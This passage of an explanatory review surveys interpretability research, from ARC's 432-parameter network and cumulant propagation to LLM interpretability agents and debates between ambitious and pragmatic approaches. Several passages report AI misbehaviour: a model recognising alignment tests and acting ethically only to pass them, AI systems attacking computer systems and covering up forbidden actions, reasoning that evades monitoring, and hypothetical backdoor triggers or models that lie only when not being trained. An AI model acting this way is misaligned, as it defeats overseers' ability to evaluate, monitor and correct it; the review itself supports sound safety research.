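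Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, proposes that much of the remainder is upkeep that doesn't depend on the next word. In a 12-layer model, about 53 components accounted for 90 percent of a typical prediction, and eight were enough to produce it when the others at that position were set to zero. About three quarters of what a layer added to the residual stream was a fixed linear transformation of its input, regardless of the next word. This would explain how parts of the model can be active without favouring a particular word. But the component counts are for one prediction at a time, so they don't show how many components the model needs for all text.

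### A large collection of word statistics?

A tiny language model may mostly store facts about which words go together, such as that "T" often follows "IN", so it may have no compact algorithm to find.

The best evidence for this view comes from Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. They derived formulas for the weights of a transformer without perceptrons early in its training. The formulas combine three kinds of statistics: which token directly follows which, which tokens are interchangeable because similar words come before them, and which tokens tend to appear earlier in the same text. The first kind is

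B(i, j) = P(i) · P(j after i) − P(i)/V

where P(i) is how common token i is, P(j after i) is how often j comes next, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If i makes up 1 percent of the text, j follows it a fifth of the time and V is 1,000, then B is 0.002 − 0.00001 = 0.00199. If j never follows i, B is slightly negative.

In experiments on natural text, the learned weights closely matched the formulas, even beyond the early stage. The formula for B predicts a slightly negative weight from "IN" to "utions", but the weight in Anthropic's model is large and positive. The theory gives every token its own dimension, whereas Anthropic's model represents 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions. Its weights may therefore be word statistics plus the errors from compressing them.

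Larger models also follow simple statistics in some contexts. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compared models with up to 160 million parameters to rules that predict the next token from counts of short sequences. The rules approximated a model well in contexts where separately trained copies of it made similar predictions.

The single-weight descriptions seem to fit this picture, since most of them just list a few tokens, but the method could express little else. The quote circuit doesn't fit, because it carries information across whatever text lies between the two quotation marks. *TinyStories* (2023) also reports that models with one layer, or with only 2.5 million parameters, can acquire some factual knowledge, and that slightly larger ones show some reasoning. A tiny model probably combines many statistics with a smaller number of mechanisms like the quote circuit.

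A full explanation of the statistical part might have to be a long list. ARC's surprise accounting allows such a list only if its total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation, which for Anthropic's model can't exceed about 93 million (32 for each parameter). Two bits of surprise for each of the 50 million remaining virtual weights would add up to 100 million, so the explanation would have to describe patterns among the statistics instead of listing them one by one.

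Gao and colleagues gave their sparse models an extra table with an entry for every pair of tokens, about 4 million in all, so that the other weights didn't have to store the simplest statistics, how often one token follows another. A person can know what the table does without reading every entry. Understanding it in ARC's sense would take more, because an estimate of the model's accuracy also depends on the values in the table.

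## Can the search for explanations be automated?

Explaining networks by hand is slow, even for simple circuits, and ARC has still not finished explaining its 432-parameter network. Researchers are therefore trying to automate the work with algorithms that calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, software that rewrites a network as a short program, and language models that run experiments as a human researcher would.

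### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC's main algorithm is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. The algorithm describes all the possible inputs at once with a probability distribution and calculates how each layer changes that distribution, whereas sampling runs the network on one input after another.

Take a single ReLU neuron that receives a number z from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its average output is

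average of ReLU(z) = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A similar formula gives a variance of about 0.341.

In the next layer, the inputs no longer follow a bell curve. Suppose a neuron there computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two neurons like the one above, with independent inputs. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it followed a bell curve, the average output would be √0.682 × 0.399, or about 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high partly because h₁ and h₂ are both zero a quarter of the time, which puts a spike at zero in the distribution of the difference.

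Cumulants are numbers that describe such departures. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For a bell curve, all the higher ones are zero. In this example, the third is also zero, but the fourth is about 0.56. Correcting for it lowers the estimate to 0.313, which removes about a third of the error.

Increasing the width reduces the error far more. If the neuron adds up 128 independent differences of this kind instead of one, their sum follows a bell curve so closely that even the uncorrected estimate is off by only about 0.04 percent.

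For a whole network, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each table of weights, combine the cumulants according to the weights. This step adds no error.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a sum of polynomials and use it to estimate the new cumulants. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the sum begins 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).
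4. Repeat until the last layer, where the means are the estimated average outputs.

The polynomials in step 3 are only approximate. At z = 2 the three terms give 2.00, which is right, but at z = −1 they give −0.10 instead of 0.

The algorithm also has to leave out most cumulants. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants and 17 million third-order ones, so the user picks a highest order, K, and the algorithm ignores nearly everything above it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) identifies which approximations are safe. In a wide random network, two different neurons are almost uncorrelated, so a rough estimate of their covariance adds little error. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink as the network widens, so the algorithm has to calculate it more carefully. Without this more careful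 calculation and a related adjustment, the error no longer fell as the network widened.

### Faster than sampling on random networks

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network to reach a typical error of ε. Each run takes about n² operations per layer, where n is the width, so the total is of order n²/ε². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that the best version of their method needs only order n/ε² operations. The proof covers random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough ε.

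In experiments on ReLU networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needed for the same accuracy. With two hidden layers the advantage was around a thousandfold, but with eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It is also often slower than sampling on an actual computer, which ARC attributes to not having seriously tried to optimise the code for hardware.

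The algorithm's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input was above 3, so that the average output became a probability. With the compute needed for about 5,700 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30 percent. Sampling with the same compute would almost always produce no such event.

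None of this carries over easily to the 432-parameter network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. For their network with four hidden layers, L/n is 1/64, so each extra order should help a lot. For ARC's recurrent network, written out as ten layers of 16 neurons, L/n is 5/8, so each extra order should help much less. A recurrent network also reuses the same weights at every step. ARC expects this to make estimation much harder even when the weights are random, because complicated structure is more likely to arise by chance.

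### Advice for trained networks

Training can also create patterns that the algorithm leaves out. Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1, and the trained weights make the third output the product of the other two. Each output averages 0 and no two are correlated. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would treat the neurons as independent and give a probability of 1/8 that all three are +1, but the true probability is 1/4.

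ARC has made partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. It plans to give the estimator advice in the form of tables of polynomial coefficients that describe what the network computes before the final activation function. The estimator would then calculate cumulants from the tables by summing an infinite series. Brute force is enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. ARC was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme widths when it wrote *Competing with sampling*.

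For deeper networks, the advice would specify which higher-order cumulants matter, and an algorithm would update the advice after every step of gradient descent. One idea is for the advice to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. For example, a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the pattern that matters might then be in the scrambled result instead of in the weights.

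Building the advice alongside training avoids a search for an explanation afterwards. ARC's proposal allows the explaining algorithm roughly as much computing time as training itself, so training and explaining a model might take twice as much computing time as training alone.

The estimator might not be able to check the advice. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. An algorithm with access to the selection process can report that the average is high, but it can't give a short argument for this from the weights, so the estimator has to use the report without checking it. ARC accepts this because it wants a guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training, which doesn't require checking each piece of advice.

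### Turning a network into a program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that automates a more traditional kind of explanation. It turns a small recurrent network into a Python program in four stages.

It first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly in testing, trying five random starting points for each size. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes, mainly by choosing better coordinates for the hidden state, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

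Next, it runs the network on many examples and looks for a pattern in the hidden states. If the states fall into four tight clusters, they may stand for two bits. If they lie on a regular grid, they may stand for whole numbers. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can be written as 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2. Each update of the network then becomes an entry in a lookup table, and the last stage searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

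For adding two binary numbers, MIPS found these rules, where c and d are the next digits of the two numbers:

new digit = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is the method children learn for adding on paper, applied to binary numbers. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1), the program reads from the right. It writes 0 and carries 1, writes 0 and carries 1 again, then writes 1, which gives 100 (4). Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the rules work for binary numbers of any length.

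MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given only examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that it did not. The researchers had already dropped tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS's failures come from the extraction. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, and no neat formula fitted it. In other cases the network used continuous quantities instead of a limited set of states, as when finding the most common number in a list.

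MIPS could extract addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. It also failed to extract the running maximum (the largest number seen so far), which ARC found by hand in two neurons of its 432-parameter network. ARC's network takes any real numbers as inputs, so its hidden states don't form a limited set. Because MIPS reads hidden states from recorded runs, it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense even when it succeeds.

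*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes two later methods that extract programs from transformers. One trains a model to recover the original program from the weights of a Tracr network. The other rewrites a trained transformer as a program and uses interventions to find a small part that is enough for the task. The transformers in both cases are small.

### Language models as interpreters

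A language model can choose its own experiments, so it isn't limited to bits and whole numbers. Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested this approach in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), using 84 of InterpBench's transformers, whose planted circuits have a total of 163 components. The language model received the circuit and five examples of the task. For each component, it recorded activations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the proposal by changing activations. If the test refuted the proposal, the model could revise it and try again, for up to three attempts in total.

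| Language model | Correct type of role | Quality of description (out of 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder (30 billion parameters) | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores for the type of role look better than they are, because there were only five types and always choosing the most common one would have scored 44 percent. The descriptions were much weaker. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each marked every description, including their own, and the lower mark counted.

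The three strongest models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, and most of their mistakes were in the tests. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Other tests checked only part of a claim. For example, one model proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words, but its experiment didn't test whether the component combined that information.

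The models could often find the correct answer without a proper test. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the models identified the task only 1 to 14 percentage points less often. The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without prescribing any stages. It identified the task as often as the structured version did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it guessed from the examples without loading the network.

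Guessing works less well when a network contains misleading signals. Khan and colleagues also tested this on a 10-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at identifying tasks in the planted circuits, described only one correctly, because it often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause.

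A model may have memorised the published analysis of a circuit, a problem that planted circuits avoid. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those in six published circuit analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses. The experts' answers weren't always reliable either. One attention head they had labelled as attending to the previous word or word fragment attended most to it in only 42 percent of 150 new texts. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per component but did no better than a single request to the same model with a standard set of results attached.

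### Reading the weights directly

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read a list of a network's 17,253 weights and name the game the network was trained to play, without running any code. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) pointed out that the inputs were labelled squares of a board. A few lines of code can turn the weights leaving each square into a heatmap from which a person can often recognise the game at a glance.

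Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute then trained networks on three games of their own in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra usually identified where things were on the board but missed most of the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing while standing on it. Astra named the game correctly every time but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

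It did far better on a network that Astra had written to play the game Breakout. Only 815 of that network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the weights into a Python program, using code to analyse them but without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. When given badly written networks, the models produced programs that reproduced the mistakes too, so they weren't simply writing a good Breakout player. But these networks, like Tracr's, have an orderly program behind their weights, which a trained network may not have.

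A larger benchmark shows the same divide. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems that included reading, repairing and compressing small networks. Astra could write analysis programs but could run a network only 50 times. It solved 83 percent of the problems, including all 448 where the weights alone determined the answer. Those 448 included finding the highest output of a six-layer ReLU network over a range of inputs. Astra solved 69 percent of the problems where the answer depended on how a network behaved on real data that Astra didn't have.

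Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. In those the researchers analysed, Astra had relied on an unchecked assumption, such as that a network was linear or that similar weights meant similar behaviour. The overall score is a poor measure of how hard such problems are in general, because the researchers made many of them harder until Astra began to fail. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a sample from the ten tasks where Astra did worst.

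### When the explanation is too long to read

ARC only needs explanations that an algorithm can use, and researchers could test the resulting estimates on networks whose failure rates they can measure. For some claims, a computer can check the explanation itself. In one kind of problem in Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's benchmark, the solver must determine whether two ReLU networks agree on every input in a range. A correct "yes" can come with a certificate that a program can verify, even if checking it by hand would be tedious.

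But someone has to choose the question first. A person reading the Breakout programs can notice that the network ignores the bricks and tracks only the ball, even without having asked about it. An estimate of the network's average score wouldn't show this. Readable explanations have also given people ideas they could use elsewhere. ARC's description of five neurons led to a better hand-built network, and the patterns in the nuclear physics network led to a better way of correcting physicists' formulas.

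Sometimes a program is long only because it hasn't been simplified. When MIPS ran without its simplifying stage, it turned one network into a program with five interlocking updates and constants such as 198 and 483. Adding the stage produced a program that stores the last five numbers and sums them. The two programs give the same answers, but it is easy to see what they do only from the simplified one.

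For networks that have no short, simple explanation, a language model could read the long one and answer questions about it. Its answers would also need testing. Astra's account of Whac-A-Mole was short, clear and mostly right about the board, but it would have misled readers about how to hit a mole.

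## What do tiny models show about understanding large language models?

Nobody has completely explained ARC's 432-parameter network, and large language models have billions or trillions of parameters. Researchers draw different conclusions from this. ARC thinks the field has to explain small networks before it can explain large ones. Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have shifted from seeking complete explanations to working on safety problems in current models. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, thinks large models are much easier to interpret than the early evidence suggested.

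### The prerequisite argument

ARC argues for starting with small networks because researchers who can't explain a few hundred parameters can't expect to explain billions. A method that can explain any trained network must also work on small ones, so as long as no method can explain the 432-parameter network, nobody has a fully general one.

This argument would not apply to a method that worked only on large networks. In other fields, large systems are sometimes easier to predict than small ones. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas much more easily than the long-term paths of three stars orbiting one another, because the irregularities of many molecules average out. ARC's estimates for random networks improve with width for a similar reason, and a network 16 neurons wide is very narrow. Someone might therefore learn to estimate the average behaviour of wide trained networks before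 anyone explains the narrow one.

Averaging helps less when a large model has to compute something exactly. If a prompt asks for the second-largest of ten numbers, some part of the model has to do the same job as ARC's network, and an explanation of the model's accuracy has to cover that part. That part may be tidier than ARC's network, because a large model can use more neurons. ARC's clean hand-built design needs 22 hidden neurons, and the trained network has only 16. Even so, someone would have to find that part and work out how often the rest of the model interferes with it.

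### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano compares neural networks with other computations that surprised people at first. For example, someone might expect simulated billiard balls to spread evenly over the table but find more of them on one side. In nearly every such case, he argues, people have eventually understood the cause well enough to derive roughly the right answer. Nobody can do this for a language model. We can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but we can't deduce the rate from its weights. Christiano thinks the model differs from the billiard table only in being far more complex.

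His plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second, which he rates below 50 percent, is that explanations aren't much harder to find than the behaviour itself. The 10 percent chance that he gives ARC is for reaching all three of its most ambitious goals:

- Algorithms find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently.
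- They also work on models trained on real-world data, where some of what a model does reflects facts about the world that nobody could deduce from the computation alone.
- The resulting estimates are as accurate as ARC wants, even for questions that sampling can't answer.

Christiano considers these odds good enough because he sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing ways of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

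These are Christiano's personal judgements, and he leads the organisation. The 432-parameter network is only indirect evidence against his second bet. People failed to explain it by reading its weights, but Christiano hopes to find explanations by gradient descent too, once researchers know how to set up the search.

### The pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda was the first author of the study that reported fully reverse engineering a network for modular addition. In late 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks completely. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a proxy task whose measurable result tracks progress on that problem, and prefers the simplest method that works.

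Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers then subtracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to awareness of being tested while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8 percent.

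They could do this without knowing how most of the model worked. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness and may have had side effects, so the model wouldn't necessarily misbehave 8 percent of the time outside tests. But the 8 percent figure was good evidence that the original result was misleading. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of direction, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

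The DeepMind team says the useful applications of interpretability so far have come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. The team doesn't rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time and money, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls on more researchers who share the team's goals to take the pragmatic approach. Nanda has been blunter. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised his view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

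*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes how models think at other levels of detail.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for monitoring it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring a model's activations might catch what it doesn't write down. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need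 to find out why. Anthropic's team also wants to predict the effects of alignment training, which Lindsey says often generalises poorly.

These reasons are mainly about urgency, and they would apply even if researchers could fully explain a large model ten years from now. Tiny models give some idea of how much work that would take. When other Anthropic researchers removed the least effective connections from a one-layer language model, they still had about 50 million left to read.

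### Replies from the ambitious side

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of sparse transformers, responded to the pragmatic turn by rejecting reports that ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which aims to understand fully how networks work, is dead. Gao argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and says that researchers are finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits.

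Two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour but need different repairs. For example, someone who tested the two absolute-value networks only between −1 and 1 would not know which one to fix.

Gao's work offers some support for the ambitious aim, since his team used a readable circuit to predict the bracket-counting error. However, sparse models take a lot of compute to train, and Drori's experiments showed that readable circuits can misrepresent what the full model does.

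A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questioned what full understanding would mean. The world is very detailed and AI systems absorb much of that detail, so no one could hold a complete explanation in their head. A more modest aim is for a person to be able to answer any specific question about the model, given plenty of time. ARC avoids the problem by having an algorithm, rather than a person, use the explanation.

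Other researchers objected to choosing projects by their expected payoff. One commenter on DeepMind's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, so researchers should usually prefer those if they might be enough. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits pragmatic researchers with grounding their work in real behaviour and data, but argues that both camps miss something important.

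### Cammarata's case that networks are already clean

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on reading neurons too early. They had found neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs and attributed this to superposition, which meant they would have to untangle a network before studying it. Cammarata helped produce some of this evidence and now thinks he and others misread it.

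The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. In 2019, he and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They had assumed later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata says nothing in the network uses it.

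He also retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been interpretable. In the retrained network, which was the same size and used the same amount of training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

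Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters. The audits assess each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these responses were unrelated.

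The 90 percent figure depends on how broadly we define a job and whether we count weak activations, as Cammarata acknowledges. If we count any history of small extensions as one job, it is also harder to say what a truly muddled neuron would look like. The retrained image networks are stronger evidence because they show that changing the architecture can make neurons much easier to interpret without enlarging the network.

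### Evidence from other studies of neurons

Some of the evidence predates the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons were as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders produce. Researchers might therefore be able to find equally small circuits using ordinary neurons, without training a second network.

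In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many separate perceptrons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

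That is a modest rise for a single token. If the original loss were 2 nats, the probability of the correct next token would typically fall by about 6 percent. But these drops multiply across tokens, so the probability of a particular 100-token passage would fall by a factor of about 330.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents describe neurons in plain language and tested the descriptions in three ways. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random texts with 95 percent accuracy. It could also imitate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. And it could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

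The last result is impressive because the descriptions were tested on new text. The first result comes from a fairly easy test. If a neuron responds to Colorado, for example, random passages are much easier to rule out than passages about neighbouring states.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel, though the two contexts have little else in common. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

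### What the critics dispute

Several researchers thought the essay promised too much. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their objections, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

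Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent conflict less than they appear to, because Cammarata is counting neurons whose function a person can describe, whereas ARC wants to calculate how a model will behave. ARC could describe 5 of the 16 neurons in its 432-parameter network, or 31 percent, but still couldn't derive the network's accuracy. Hilton's percentage seems hard to measure precisely, but his distinction between labelling parts and explaining the whole is sound.

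Cammarata accepts that some people have taken his claims too far, and says how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. That question is central because a network's output depends on how its neurons combine, so a researcher might label every neuron correctly and still not know when many small contributions will outweigh one large one.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed an acquisition of or partnership with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That interest makes independent tests more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

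### Are small networks harder per parameter?

A small network may have to use each weight for several jobs, while a large one has enough weights to keep the jobs separate. Results from language models partly support this. Keane found that silencing almost any neuron in ARC's 432-parameter network badly damaged its accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model and found that only about 2 percent of the components in use mattered much at a typical position in a text.

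*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026), tests how this changes with size. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measures how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, the same limit as in Goodfire's study. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
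|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The larger model has 100 times as many parameters but needs only about 20 times as many neurons per token, so it is sparser for its size. It is still harder to explain in full, because a single prediction involves about 286,000 neurons and other predictions use different ones. In the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models that inneratom-ai tested, the share of neurons needed per token also fell with size while the number rose, though by much less.

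Their study also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent left out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, Goodfire's procedure kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. A more efficient choice could reduce this to 12 percent, which is still sparse.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked especially selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. A full explanation of such a model would therefore need to cover both the router and the neurons it feeds.

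Cammarata's image networks suggest that small size alone doesn't make a network messy, since even the smallest ones had readable neurons. A small network can represent broad categories cleanly if its task allows rough answers, but ARC's task requires the network to output an exact position. How hard a network is to understand may therefore depend less on its number of parameters than on how much precision the task requires from each one.

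### One lesson that carried over and one that misled

In 2021, Anthropic researchers explained how a two-layer transformer without perceptrons continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. An attention head in the first layer marks "Lovelace" as the word that followed "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in the next layer uses that mark to find "Lovelace" and copy it, so the transformer predicts "Lovelace" as the next word.

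Researchers call the second kind of head an induction head. In 2022, Anthropic reported heads with the same behaviour in much larger language models, though its evidence about what these heads contribute was stronger for small models. Copying repeated text is useful to a language model of any size, which helps explain why the mechanism also appears in larger models.

Toy models of superposition were a less reliable guide. They helped persuade researchers that a network's real features are spread across its neurons, which led to sparse autoencoders. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on the method, mostly measuring how well an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that, in hindsight, it was unclear how those scores related to whether the features were useful.

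The team learned more by testing a prediction. If autoencoders find meaningful features, a classifier that uses a few of them should handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier. It generally did no better. Autoencoders also did poorly at helping models unlearn information.

Superposition may still happen in large models, and the autoencoders may just be bad at finding features, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues. But in the basic toy model, the experimenters made the features unrelated, so any sharing between them was bound to look arbitrary. Concepts in ordinary text and images are often related, and a neuron that responds to several of them may be responding to something they share. The copying mechanism came from a small model trained on ordinary text, so it didn't depend on an assumption about how features are related.

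### Explaining everything or answering one question

Many safety questions can be answered without a complete explanation of the model. To show that Claude Sonnet 4.5's test results were misleading, researchers only needed evidence that the model recognised tests and behaved differently as a result.

It can also be enough to explain a difference between two models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find deliberately hidden behaviours. It also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A quiz could have missed this, because the models did give fewer correct answers.

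Neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that only wants to filter harmful text may be better off with a classifier, even if nobody can explain how it works.

Showing that something is absent is much harder. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when its input contains a secret password. The password never appears in ordinary text, so removing every neuron involved in this behavior would leave the average loss unchanged. A study could discard those neurons as unimportant and still report that the rest reproduce the model almost perfectly.

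The choice of texts matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still work on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. To someone worried about rare failures, this matters more than how well the descriptions work on typical text.

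ARC hopes to answer questions of this kind by explaining why a model behaves well in training. One model might generally tell the truth, while another does so only when it believes it is being trained. The two would look the same during training, but Christiano argues that a mechanistic explanation could distinguish them and predict when the second would start to lie.

Such an explanation could ignore much of what the model has learned, but it would have to account for every part that could change the answer.
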